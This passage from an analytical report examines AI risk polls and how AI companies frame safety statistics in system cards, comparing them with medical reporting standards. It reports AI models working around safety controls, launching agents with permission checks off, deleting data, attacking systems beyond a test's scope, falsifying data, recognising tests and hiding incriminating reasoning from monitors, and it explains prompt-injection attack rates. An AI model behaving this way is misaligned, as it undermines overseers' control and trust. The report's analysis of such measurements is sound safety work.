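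About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

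The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer. The median can jump by a whole range when a few people near the centre cross a boundary, and a person who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%. The six-point rise in the mean better summarises how much the audience changed.

That rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The cause is less clear, because everyone attended the talk and there was no comparison group. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people, but they may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even though the survey was anonymous, or thought more about the question the second time. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to skip the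 second, the matched sample exaggerates the change. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted.

Self-selection is a separate problem, because people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. This helps explain why their median was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The wording also contributed, because the Harvard question told people to assume little outside interference with AI companies, whereas the researchers could allow for regulation that might reduce the risk. Four of the seven ranges also lay above 40%, which may have made high answers seem more acceptable, just as the low buttons in the AI Impacts poll may have done for low answers.

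Attendees who said they had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because they had more to learn. However, the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so attendees who were surprised by the talk may have rated their prior knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

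These 89 people gave higher estimates after the event than before it, but the study can't show how much the arguments contributed or how they would affect the general public. Soares, who was measuring the effect of his own talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. A stronger design would have filled the seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out.

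### Does a higher estimate mean more support for regulation?

Audience members in the Harvard survey also said whether AI risk should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed that it should, although 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% must have held both views. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%. Total agreement had so little room to rise that the event could hardly have shown whether a higher probability leads to more support. Agreeing that AI risk is a priority also does not commit anyone to supporting a particular law.

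In Politico's poll, which included a policy question, 48% of respondents said that AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% said development should continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% saw such a risk without choosing a pause. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% backed a pause, compared with 70% and 58% of Harris voters.

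The options a poll offers also affect these figures. Quinnipiac's respondents chose among four positions, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many of those who chose Politico's pause would probably have accepted a milder option.

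The AI Policy Institute tried to test whether support for regulation persists when the wording of the question changes. The institute is not neutral; its *New Polling* (2026) describes its work as educating policymakers and the public, and refers to an "urgent need". In its June survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. But the questions also described different policies, from mandatory standards to a formal review like the one for new drugs, so the 19-point range combines the effect of wording with people's opinions of the policies.

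The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with users alone responsible for anything illegal. Only 8% chose no regulation, which few politicians would defend in that form. A choice between required and voluntary government review was closer to the real debate, and 65% chose required review while 22% chose voluntary. The lowest figure, 59%, was for national-security testing. The published question for this item mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AI Policy Institute, 2026), so listing frightening dangers doesn't guarantee the most support. Listing them may affect who supports a policy, because Republicans favoured this testing more than Democrats did (65% to 56%), while Democrats were slightly more supportive of mandatory standards.

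The same survey included a cleaner comparison, in which the wording of a local ban on data centres stayed the same but the alternative changed. The ban won 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative had safety rules and other protections. The difference doesn't imply that respondents were inconsistent, because someone who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least would choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second. A headline that "57% want to ban data centres" would mislead readers about that person's views.

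The institute's finding that 86% support a guaranteed off switch comes from an agree-or-disagree question. Such questions tend to inflate support because some people agree with whatever statement they read, and this one mentioned no drawback. But Quinnipiac also found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so broad support for safety rules is not just a product of the institute's questions.

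That support needn't depend on fear of extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could favour strict regulation even if he thought the chance of extinction was zero, so a lower extinction estimate would give him no reason to change his mind.

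An experiment on framing would therefore have to measure stated probability and policy support separately. If "1 in 10" evokes more frightening images than "10%", as the clinicians' reactions to James Jones suggest, it might increase support for regulation without changing anyone's estimate. A format may also raise estimates without changing policy views.

People's beliefs about AI risk also differ from their political priorities. In The Argument's survey, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first. In CNN's September poll, which didn't limit respondents to two issues, 64% of registered voters said AI and data centres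 would be very important in the midterm elections. Events over the summer may have raised that figure, but the two questions would probably have produced very different answers even on the same day.

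## How do AI companies report safety gains?

AI companies can count many of their systems' failures, which isn't possible for human extinction. They publish the results in release posts and in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. To judge how much safer a model has become, readers need the old and new failure rates and an explanation of what they measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often provide only some of this information, and the way they present it doesn't always make them look good.

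### Distressed users of ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version of 15 August. It also estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

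OpenAI calls such mental health conversations "extremely rare". Its post doesn't give the number of users, but *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people and 0.07% is at least 560,000. The 0.15% group can accurately be described as "rare", since a randomly chosen user has about a 1 in 670 chance of being in it, or as "over a million people". The count is more useful to someone planning crisis services. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

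The number of people also depends on the period counted. If the same 1.2 million people had these conversations every week, the total for a year would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. OpenAI's weekly share doesn't show where the yearly total falls between these two figures.

The 0.15% is also hard to measure. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where false alarms are common. If the true share were 0.10%, and the detection system found 80% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of all users, 0.08% correctly and 0.07% wrongly. Nearly half of the flags would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

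Readers can't calculate how many bad answers ChatGPT gives the 1.2 million users who discuss suicide with it, because OpenAI doesn't say how often it fell short in ordinary use before the update. Suppose each of these users has one such conversation a week. If 10% of those conversations went badly before the update, a 65% reduction would lower the weekly number from 120,000 to 42,000. If only 1% did, it would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. The bad answers may also vary widely in severity, because OpenAI counts any response that does "not fully comply" with its guidelines, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

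OpenAI does report failure rates on tests of difficult conversations. The table lists these rates alongside the company's estimates for ordinary use and ratings by mental health clinicians.

| | Fall in ordinary use | Failures on the difficult test | Fall on that test | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
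| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI could have described the improvement for psychosis and mania as 39%, 65% or 89%. The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. They rated between 507 and 677 responses in each area and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's headline used the estimates for ordinary use, although two of the three test results showed larger improvements.

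Whether a company reports satisfactory or unsatisfactory answers also changes how large the gain seems. On the suicide and self-harm test, satisfactory answers rose from 77% to 91%, an increase of 18%. Unsatisfactory answers fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. Both describe the same 14-point change, much as survival and mortality rates describe the same drug trial.

Other results didn't improve, and the headline doesn't mention them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and that the rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may be due to chance.

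### When use grows faster than safety improves

A company can make its product much safer per conversation and still cause more harm in total. For example, if a company cuts a hypothetical chatbot's failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1% of conversations while use grows from one million to ten million conversations a month, monthly failures rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per month | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
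| Failure rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Failures per month | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The company can truthfully announce that it has cut failures per conversation by 80%, or by 0.4 percentage points, and a critic can reply, also truthfully, that total failures have doubled. The improvement prevents 40,000 of the 50,000 failures that would otherwise occur each month, but even with an 80% lower rate, total failures rise if use grows more than fivefold.

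Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the failure rate, because other people's conversations don't affect their own risk. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of failures. That number alone would be a poor measure of the company's engineering, since it would rise if more people used the chatbot, even if the chatbot stayed just as safe.

### Half as many flags

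OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The summary doesn't give either model's rate, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol received 73 flags in 54,218 tasks and Astra received 34. That is a relative reduction of 53% and an absolute reduction of about 0.07 percentage points, or one fewer flag for every 1,390 tasks. Because there were so few flags, the relative reduction is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 30% to 69%.

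These flags cover behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Less serious flags were far more common. They fell by a smaller percentage but by a much larger number, equivalent to about 3,200 fewer tasks with a flag. The table also shows OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, where the failures included unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data.

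| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, serious flags | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% | 0.07 points |
| Coding tasks, less serious flags | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% | 5.8 points |
| Office work, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% | 5.0 points |
| Office work, without it | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% | 15.4 points |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask for approval. Users get it by default, so the 63% figure describes their situation better than the 82% figure, although both rows compare the same two models.

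For the coding simulation, OpenAI used past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce the next turn, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risks inside the company than for measuring safety among customers, who give Codex different work.

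An AI monitor assigned the flags, which are not confirmed failures, by examining each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could come from missed cases. For example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, which limits the problem for the worst cases. Still, the 53% measures a change in detected misbehaviour, which may differ from the change in actual misbehaviour.

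### Percentage points without a baseline, and words without numbers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, compares the new model with Gemini 3.6 Flash on automated safety tests. It reports the changes in absolute terms but omits the baseline. Violations rose by 1.17 percentage points on the main text test, fell by 0.48 points on the multilingual test, and did not change on the image test. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Google concluded that the two models perform similarly.

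Whether a rise of 1.17 percentage points is small depends on the missing baseline. If the older model broke the rules in 1% of cases, violations more than doubled. If it broke them in 20%, violations rose by only about 6%. A company that gives only percentage points can therefore make a large relative increase look trivial.

The card also omits the number of test prompts, which readers need to judge whether the change could be due to chance. At a failure rate of about 5%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 1.9 points with 1,000 prompts per model, but would seldom produce more than 0.2 points with 100,000. Google's staff reviewed the apparent failures by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. That supports Google's conclusion, but outsiders can't tell how many real violations were left. The comparison model for the tone of refusals is also unclear,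 because the column heading refers to Gemini 3.6 Flash and a footnote refers to Gemini 3 Flash.

Anthropic has sometimes described improvements without numbers. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the new model "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". That description would fit a fall in the rate of such actions from 10% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.002%. The post refers readers to the full evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports more mixed results. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model had the lowest refusal rate of the models tested for malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents. The post may accurately describe the improvements it mentions, but choosing which results to mention is emphasis framing.

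Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that during use inside the company, the model occasionally worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says this happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", and that the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing goals of its own. The card's summary doesn't give the number of monitored completions, which readers would need to work out the total number of cases. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases in a million completions, or almost 100,000 in a billion.

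Anthropic can't count catastrophes in this way, and in the same summary it describes their risk only in words. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers learn that Anthropic has become more worried, but not whether its estimate has doubled or grown tenfold. They also can't tell how much of the change comes from Anthropic thinking a catastrophe is more likely, and how much from it being less sure of its estimate.

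### One attempt or two hundred

Failure rates for deliberate attacks are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%, the same as the chance of at least one 100-year flood in a century. A company could therefore accurately report either "1%" or "63%" for the same model.

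Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported how often attacks succeeded over different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Someone quoting only one of these figures could make the model seem highly vulnerable or completely secure.

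The attempts were not independent. If they had been, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would have given a 78.6% chance of at least one success by the eighth attempt and an almost exactly 100% chance by the 200th. The most likely explanation is that 17.8% is an average over easier and harder cases. As with the couples using contraceptives, the most vulnerable cases fail early, which leaves a lower rate among the rest.

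Suppose an attack always works in 1 of every 100 situations and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but repeating the attack 100 times in the same situation still gives only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% expected if attempts were independent. Real attackers may succeed more often than this calculation predicts because they can learn from each failure, or less often if the company notices the failed attempts and blocks the account. Companies therefore need to measure success rates at several numbers of attempts, because nobody can reliably calculate them from the single-attempt rate.

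The relative reduction between two models can also depend on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of 1,810 prompt injections. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a relative reduction of 69% and an absolute reduction of 18.5 points. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult, the rates after 200 attempts would be about 98% and 69%, and the relative reduction would be only about 30%. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that the real rates would rise more slowly. Still, the 69% figure applies to attackers who stop after 15 attempts, and the relative reduction might be smaller for more persistent ones.

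Summaries of such tests can leave unclear what a percentage measures. Digital Applied (2026) reports that prompt injections in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, a relative reduction of 80%, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, that chance is 0.41%. In its own summary, Anthropic described Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and another earlier model in its vulnerability to attacks on agents, so citing the 80% reduction on one test as a measure of that overall vulnerability would be misleading.

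### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

The tests behind these figures seldom resemble ordinary use, and OpenAI repeatedly warns that the error rates are not representative of it. Many test cases are conversations that existing models handled badly. Using these cases raises the failure rate for every model, but it can also favour a new model when it is compared with those earlier models.

Suppose an old and a new chatbot each fail in 1% of ordinary conversations, and half of the conversations in which one fails also make the other fail. If a company builds a test from the old chatbot's failures, the old one will fail every item and the new one will fail half. The company could then report a 50% reduction in failures, even though customers would be no safer. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in the Astra card, saying that earlier models' lower scores on one test are to be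 expected because the test's prompts were designed to get past those models.

Small changes to a test can also change the result greatly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's general rate of such behaviour would depend on how often real users give it clear instructions in a comparable situation, so neither figure measures that rate.

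Comparing system cards from different dates is risky because companies change their tests. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card because recent models were getting nearly perfect scores. It also warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, since its policies, test sets and grading systems change. Google gives a similar warning. Comparisons within one card are safer because the company can run the older model on the new test. The older model's score may then differ from the one published at its launch.

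Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model showed such signs, the reduction in serious flags was 57%, slightly larger than before. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining tasks may include some in which a model recognised the test without writing so in its reasoning.

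Apollo Research, an outside testing group, obtained a far more dramatic result. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a relative reduction of more than 99%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, and Apollo had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Astra may simply be more honest than Sol, and a model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it, but the rates alone can't show whether it does.

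### Why companies use hard tests and relative figures

Companies have good reasons to use difficult tests despite these problems. OpenAI points out that the conversations it worries about are so rare in ordinary use that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially. Hard cases let it measure progress more precisely.

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs to check about 47,000 conversations for each model if the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% in ordinary conversations, but only about 55 if the rate falls from 50% to 25% on a hard test. When clinicians have to read every response, only the hard test is practical.

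A hard test has no natural baseline, though, because its failure rate depends on how difficult the company made it. Suppose an old model fails 50% of the questions and a new one fails 25%. If the company adds an equal number of easy questions that both models answer safely, the failure rates become 25% and 12.5%. The absolute reduction drops from 25 percentage points to 12.5, but the relative reduction is still 50%. The relative figure is therefore more meaningful for such a test, and a company that reports it isn't necessarily doing so because relative reductions are more persuasive.

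OpenAI reported that the share of prompt injections its models resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It could have described the same result as a 94% drop in the rate of successful attacks, which sounds more impressive.

A relative reduction on a hard test may not hold in ordinary use, which limits the argument for reporting relative figures. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI reported an 89% reduction in failures on the test but a 65% reduction in actual conversations. The 65% figure better reflects what users experienced, and it would be more useful alongside the underlying failure rates.

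A safeguard also doesn't necessarily remove the same share of failures from every model. In the simulated office work, the confirmation policy lowered Sol's failure rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, a relative reduction of 57%. It lowered Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%, a relative reduction of only 12%, probably because Astra already avoided most of the mistakes that the policy prevents. A business that had measured the policy's benefit with Sol and assumed the same relative reduction for Astra would have expected a failure rate of about 1.4%, less than half the 3.0% that OpenAI found.

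## Which reporting standards does the evidence support?

Medicine has had written rules for reporting trial results since the 1990s, and AI companies could adopt several of them with little change. The main AI rules, in the European Union and California, require companies to report on risk but let them choose how to express it. The medical rules help less with forecasts of extinction, where the best evidence comes from surveys about AI itself.

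### How medicine reports risk

CONSORT, a checklist for articles about randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 30 items. The 2010 version recommended reporting both the absolute and relative effect for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death. The 2025 update deleted only one item, on how widely a trial's findings apply, so the recommendation stands. The new version also recommends reporting how many people the researchers analysed in each group.

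*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 extension of the 2010 checklist, repeats the recommendation and illustrates it with a trial of two types of drug that reduce stomach acid. By day 90, 18.3% of patients in one group had died in hospital, compared with 17.5% in the other. The relative increase was 5%, and the absolute increase was 0.93 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.88. (The difference between the two percentages is slightly smaller than 0.93, presumably because the researchers adjusted for the trial's design.) The absolute figures show that "5% more deaths" means about one more death per 100 patients, and that chance could explain the difference.

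Most trials don't follow the recommendation. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% did. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found the 8% figure, suggests that journals either enforce the rule or relax it, since reporting the event rates in both groups and one measure of the effect may be enough. Reporting these is a sensible minimum, because the two rates are the figures readers most often lack.

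Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 16,604 trials, in which endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. They add that this doesn't prove endorsement was the cause, and careful researchers may prefer those journals. These studies also didn't measure whether readers understood the reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more attention to readers. *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) is its non-binding guidance on advertising drugs to the public. The FDA recommends that advertisers who give a result for people taking the drug also give the result for the control group. If they use a relative reduction, they should put the absolute figures right beside it and make them just as prominent. The FDA's example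 for a television advertisement is a single sentence that gives a 50% reduction in strokes and then, in brackets, the share of patients who had a stroke (1% of the treated group and 2% of the control group).

The FDA also recommends using one numerical format throughout and the same denominator for every count. It advises advertisers not to round a probability below 1% to a whole number, or use wording that makes a serious risk sound unimportant. In its example, a company writes that "only 2%" of patients had bleeding that required hospital treatment, and the FDA advises deleting "only". By the same standard, OpenAI should have left "extremely rare" out of its description of mental health conversations on ChatGPT.

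The FDA cites research in which people estimated a drug's benefits and risks more accurately from numbers than from words. But when the agency announced a new study in April 2024, it acknowledged that "it is not fully understood how consumers will interpret specific quantitative claims," according to AgencyIQ's *FDA makes significant qualitative changes in its final guidance on quantitative information*. The guidance gives no figures on how many advertisers follow it.

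According to *Core GRADE 6*, the standard summary table in GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, includes the relative and absolute effects, the certainty of the evidence and a plain-language summary. Researchers calculate the absolute effect by applying the relative effect to a baseline risk from studies that represent the patients. Skoetz notes that the tables routinely give absolute differences at specific time points. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues allow at most seven outcomes per table. The best design is not settled, as researchers have set out to compare the usual layout with one that replaces natural frequencies with percentages and adds a column for the absolute difference.

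An AI company could use GRADE's method by applying the relative reduction from a difficult test to the failure rate in ordinary use. The company would first have to check that the relative reduction also holds in ordinary use, which it didn't for ChatGPT's answers about psychosis and mania.

### What AI rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers companies a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify, and must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They may express an estimate as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or as a single word, such as "moderate".

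AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice and says the estimates quantify probability and severity. Requiring an estimate is an advance, but a company can comply without giving a number. An estimate given only in words can be misread, as Kennedy misread "a fair chance."

The Code's nearest equivalent to a baseline compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Companies must also give all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The glossary mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical significance as ways to show that a test is sound. These are good requirements, but the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies publish a summary, with "high-level descriptions"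 of the results, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office explained to companies how data on real use can help them assess risks. Such data could eventually give at least regulators the deployment figures that system cards often lack.

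The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The legislators wrote that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law prescribes no format and doesn't require a probability.

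The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed to have halved such a risk without giving a baseline might break this rule, though a court would have to decide. The ban doesn't cover most of the failures that companies can count, such as deleted files or bad answers to distressed users, because they are far from catastrophic.

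*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. If so, a vague summary will be hard to challenge, since outsiders won't know what it left out. From January 2027 the state will also produce an annual report on serious safety incidents, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't require developers to supply usage figures for this report, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not how many occurred per million uses.

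Neither the EU's rules nor California's set a maximum probability of catastrophe. EU signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. In California, developers set their own thresholds. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, but this wouldn't set a maximum probability either. Relying on capabilities is reasonable because people can test them, unlike the probability of a catastrophe.

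### Nine candidate standards

The table rates the evidence for nine possible standards. "Direct" means data on figures about AI show what can go wrong without the standard. "By analogy" means the evidence is from experiments on other subjects, mostly medicine. "Judgment" means the case rests mainly on reasoning.

| | Standard | Support | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Baseline, absolute and relative reduction | By analogy | Experiments with patients, professionals and local officials |
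| | Fixed denominator | By analogy | Experiments on comparing medical risks |
| | Number of failures in deployment | Judgment | Officials respond weakly to scale, but no one has tested this remedy |
| | Results over repeated attempts | Direct | Tests of attacks on AI agents |
| | Uncertainty | Judgment | Normal practice in medical trials |
| Forecasters | Outcome, date and conditions | Direct | Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters |
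| | Exact question | Direct | The same surveys |
| | Full spread of answers | Judgment | Medians conceal wide disagreement |
| | Check in a second format | Direct, but weak | One survey of graduates |

Companies that claim a safeguard cuts failures should report the baseline failure rate and both the relative and absolute reductions, because many readers can't work out the absolute reduction from the other two figures. Such a claim has the same structure as a claim that a drug prevents strokes, so the medical evidence should carry over fairly well. The experiment with local officials also found an effect in the same direction as the pooled Cochrane results on persuasion.

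Failure rates with a fixed denominator, such as failures per 10,000 tasks, are easier to compare than "1 in 740" and "1 in 1,600". Choosing what to count is harder. If an assistant fails in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and each user gives it 50 tasks a week, about 5% of users will see a failure in a given week. A company could correctly report either 0.1% of tasks or 5% of users. Experiments on matching denominators can't show which unit is best, but a company should use the same one from model to model.

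Regulators need the number of failures as well as the rate. Companies may object that usage figures are trade secrets, and SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. They could still publish a range, such as "between 1,000 and 10,000 failures a month", which would show whether a problem affects dozens of people or thousands.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the success rate for a single attack attempt isn't enough to infer the rate over many attempts. Reporting success rates for one, ten and 200 attempts would show how quickly the risk grows. Supporting this standard doesn't require an experiment on readers, because even readers who perfectly understood the single-attempt rate wouldn't know the others.

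A confidence interval matters most when a company reports no failures. If 200 independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Companies should state beside the interval that it covers chance variation in the test, but not the possibility that the monitor missed failures or that the test was unlike real use.

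An AI risk estimate should specify the outcome, the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. In Karger's group of 22 people, changing both the outcome and the period turned a 250-fold disagreement into a small one. Conditions are easier to overlook. A commenter on an essay about extinction forecasts gives the example of an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The chance that it destroys us is about zero, but someone still has to deflect it. Similarly, a low forecast for AI could depend on safety work that someone then uses the forecast to justify cutting. Forecasters should therefore say which policies and safeguards they assume, and ideally give a second estimate without them.

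**Reports should print the exact question and its answer options.** AI Impacts got median dates 69 years apart for two similar milestones, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported a predicted share of votes as a probability. Printing the question takes one or two sentences and lets readers catch such mistakes, as they did with the vote share. The answer options should be included because the choice of buttons or scenarios can also influence people.

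**The full spread.** Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. The average is 3.7%, but two of the three possibilities are well below that. The average is still the right figure for calculating expected loss, but the spread shows that research into the difficulty of alignment could change the estimate a lot.

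The graduates' estimates fell sharply when the survey switched to "1 in X" and added examples, but it is too early to discount every expert estimate given as a percentage. Researchers could randomly assign half of a survey's participants to each format and publish both medians. Someone making a personal estimate can do a simpler check by turning "5%" into "1 in 20", comparing it with a few familiar risks and asking whether it still seems right. If it doesn't, the forecaster should report both the original and revised figures instead of choosing the more convenient one.

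### Two examples rewritten

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Its system card has enough data for a better version:

> In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, an AI monitor raised 6.3 flags for serious misbehaviour per 10,000 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 13.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 7.2 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks, a reduction of 53% (95% interval: roughly 30% to 69%). The tasks came from OpenAI employees and may not represent customers' work.

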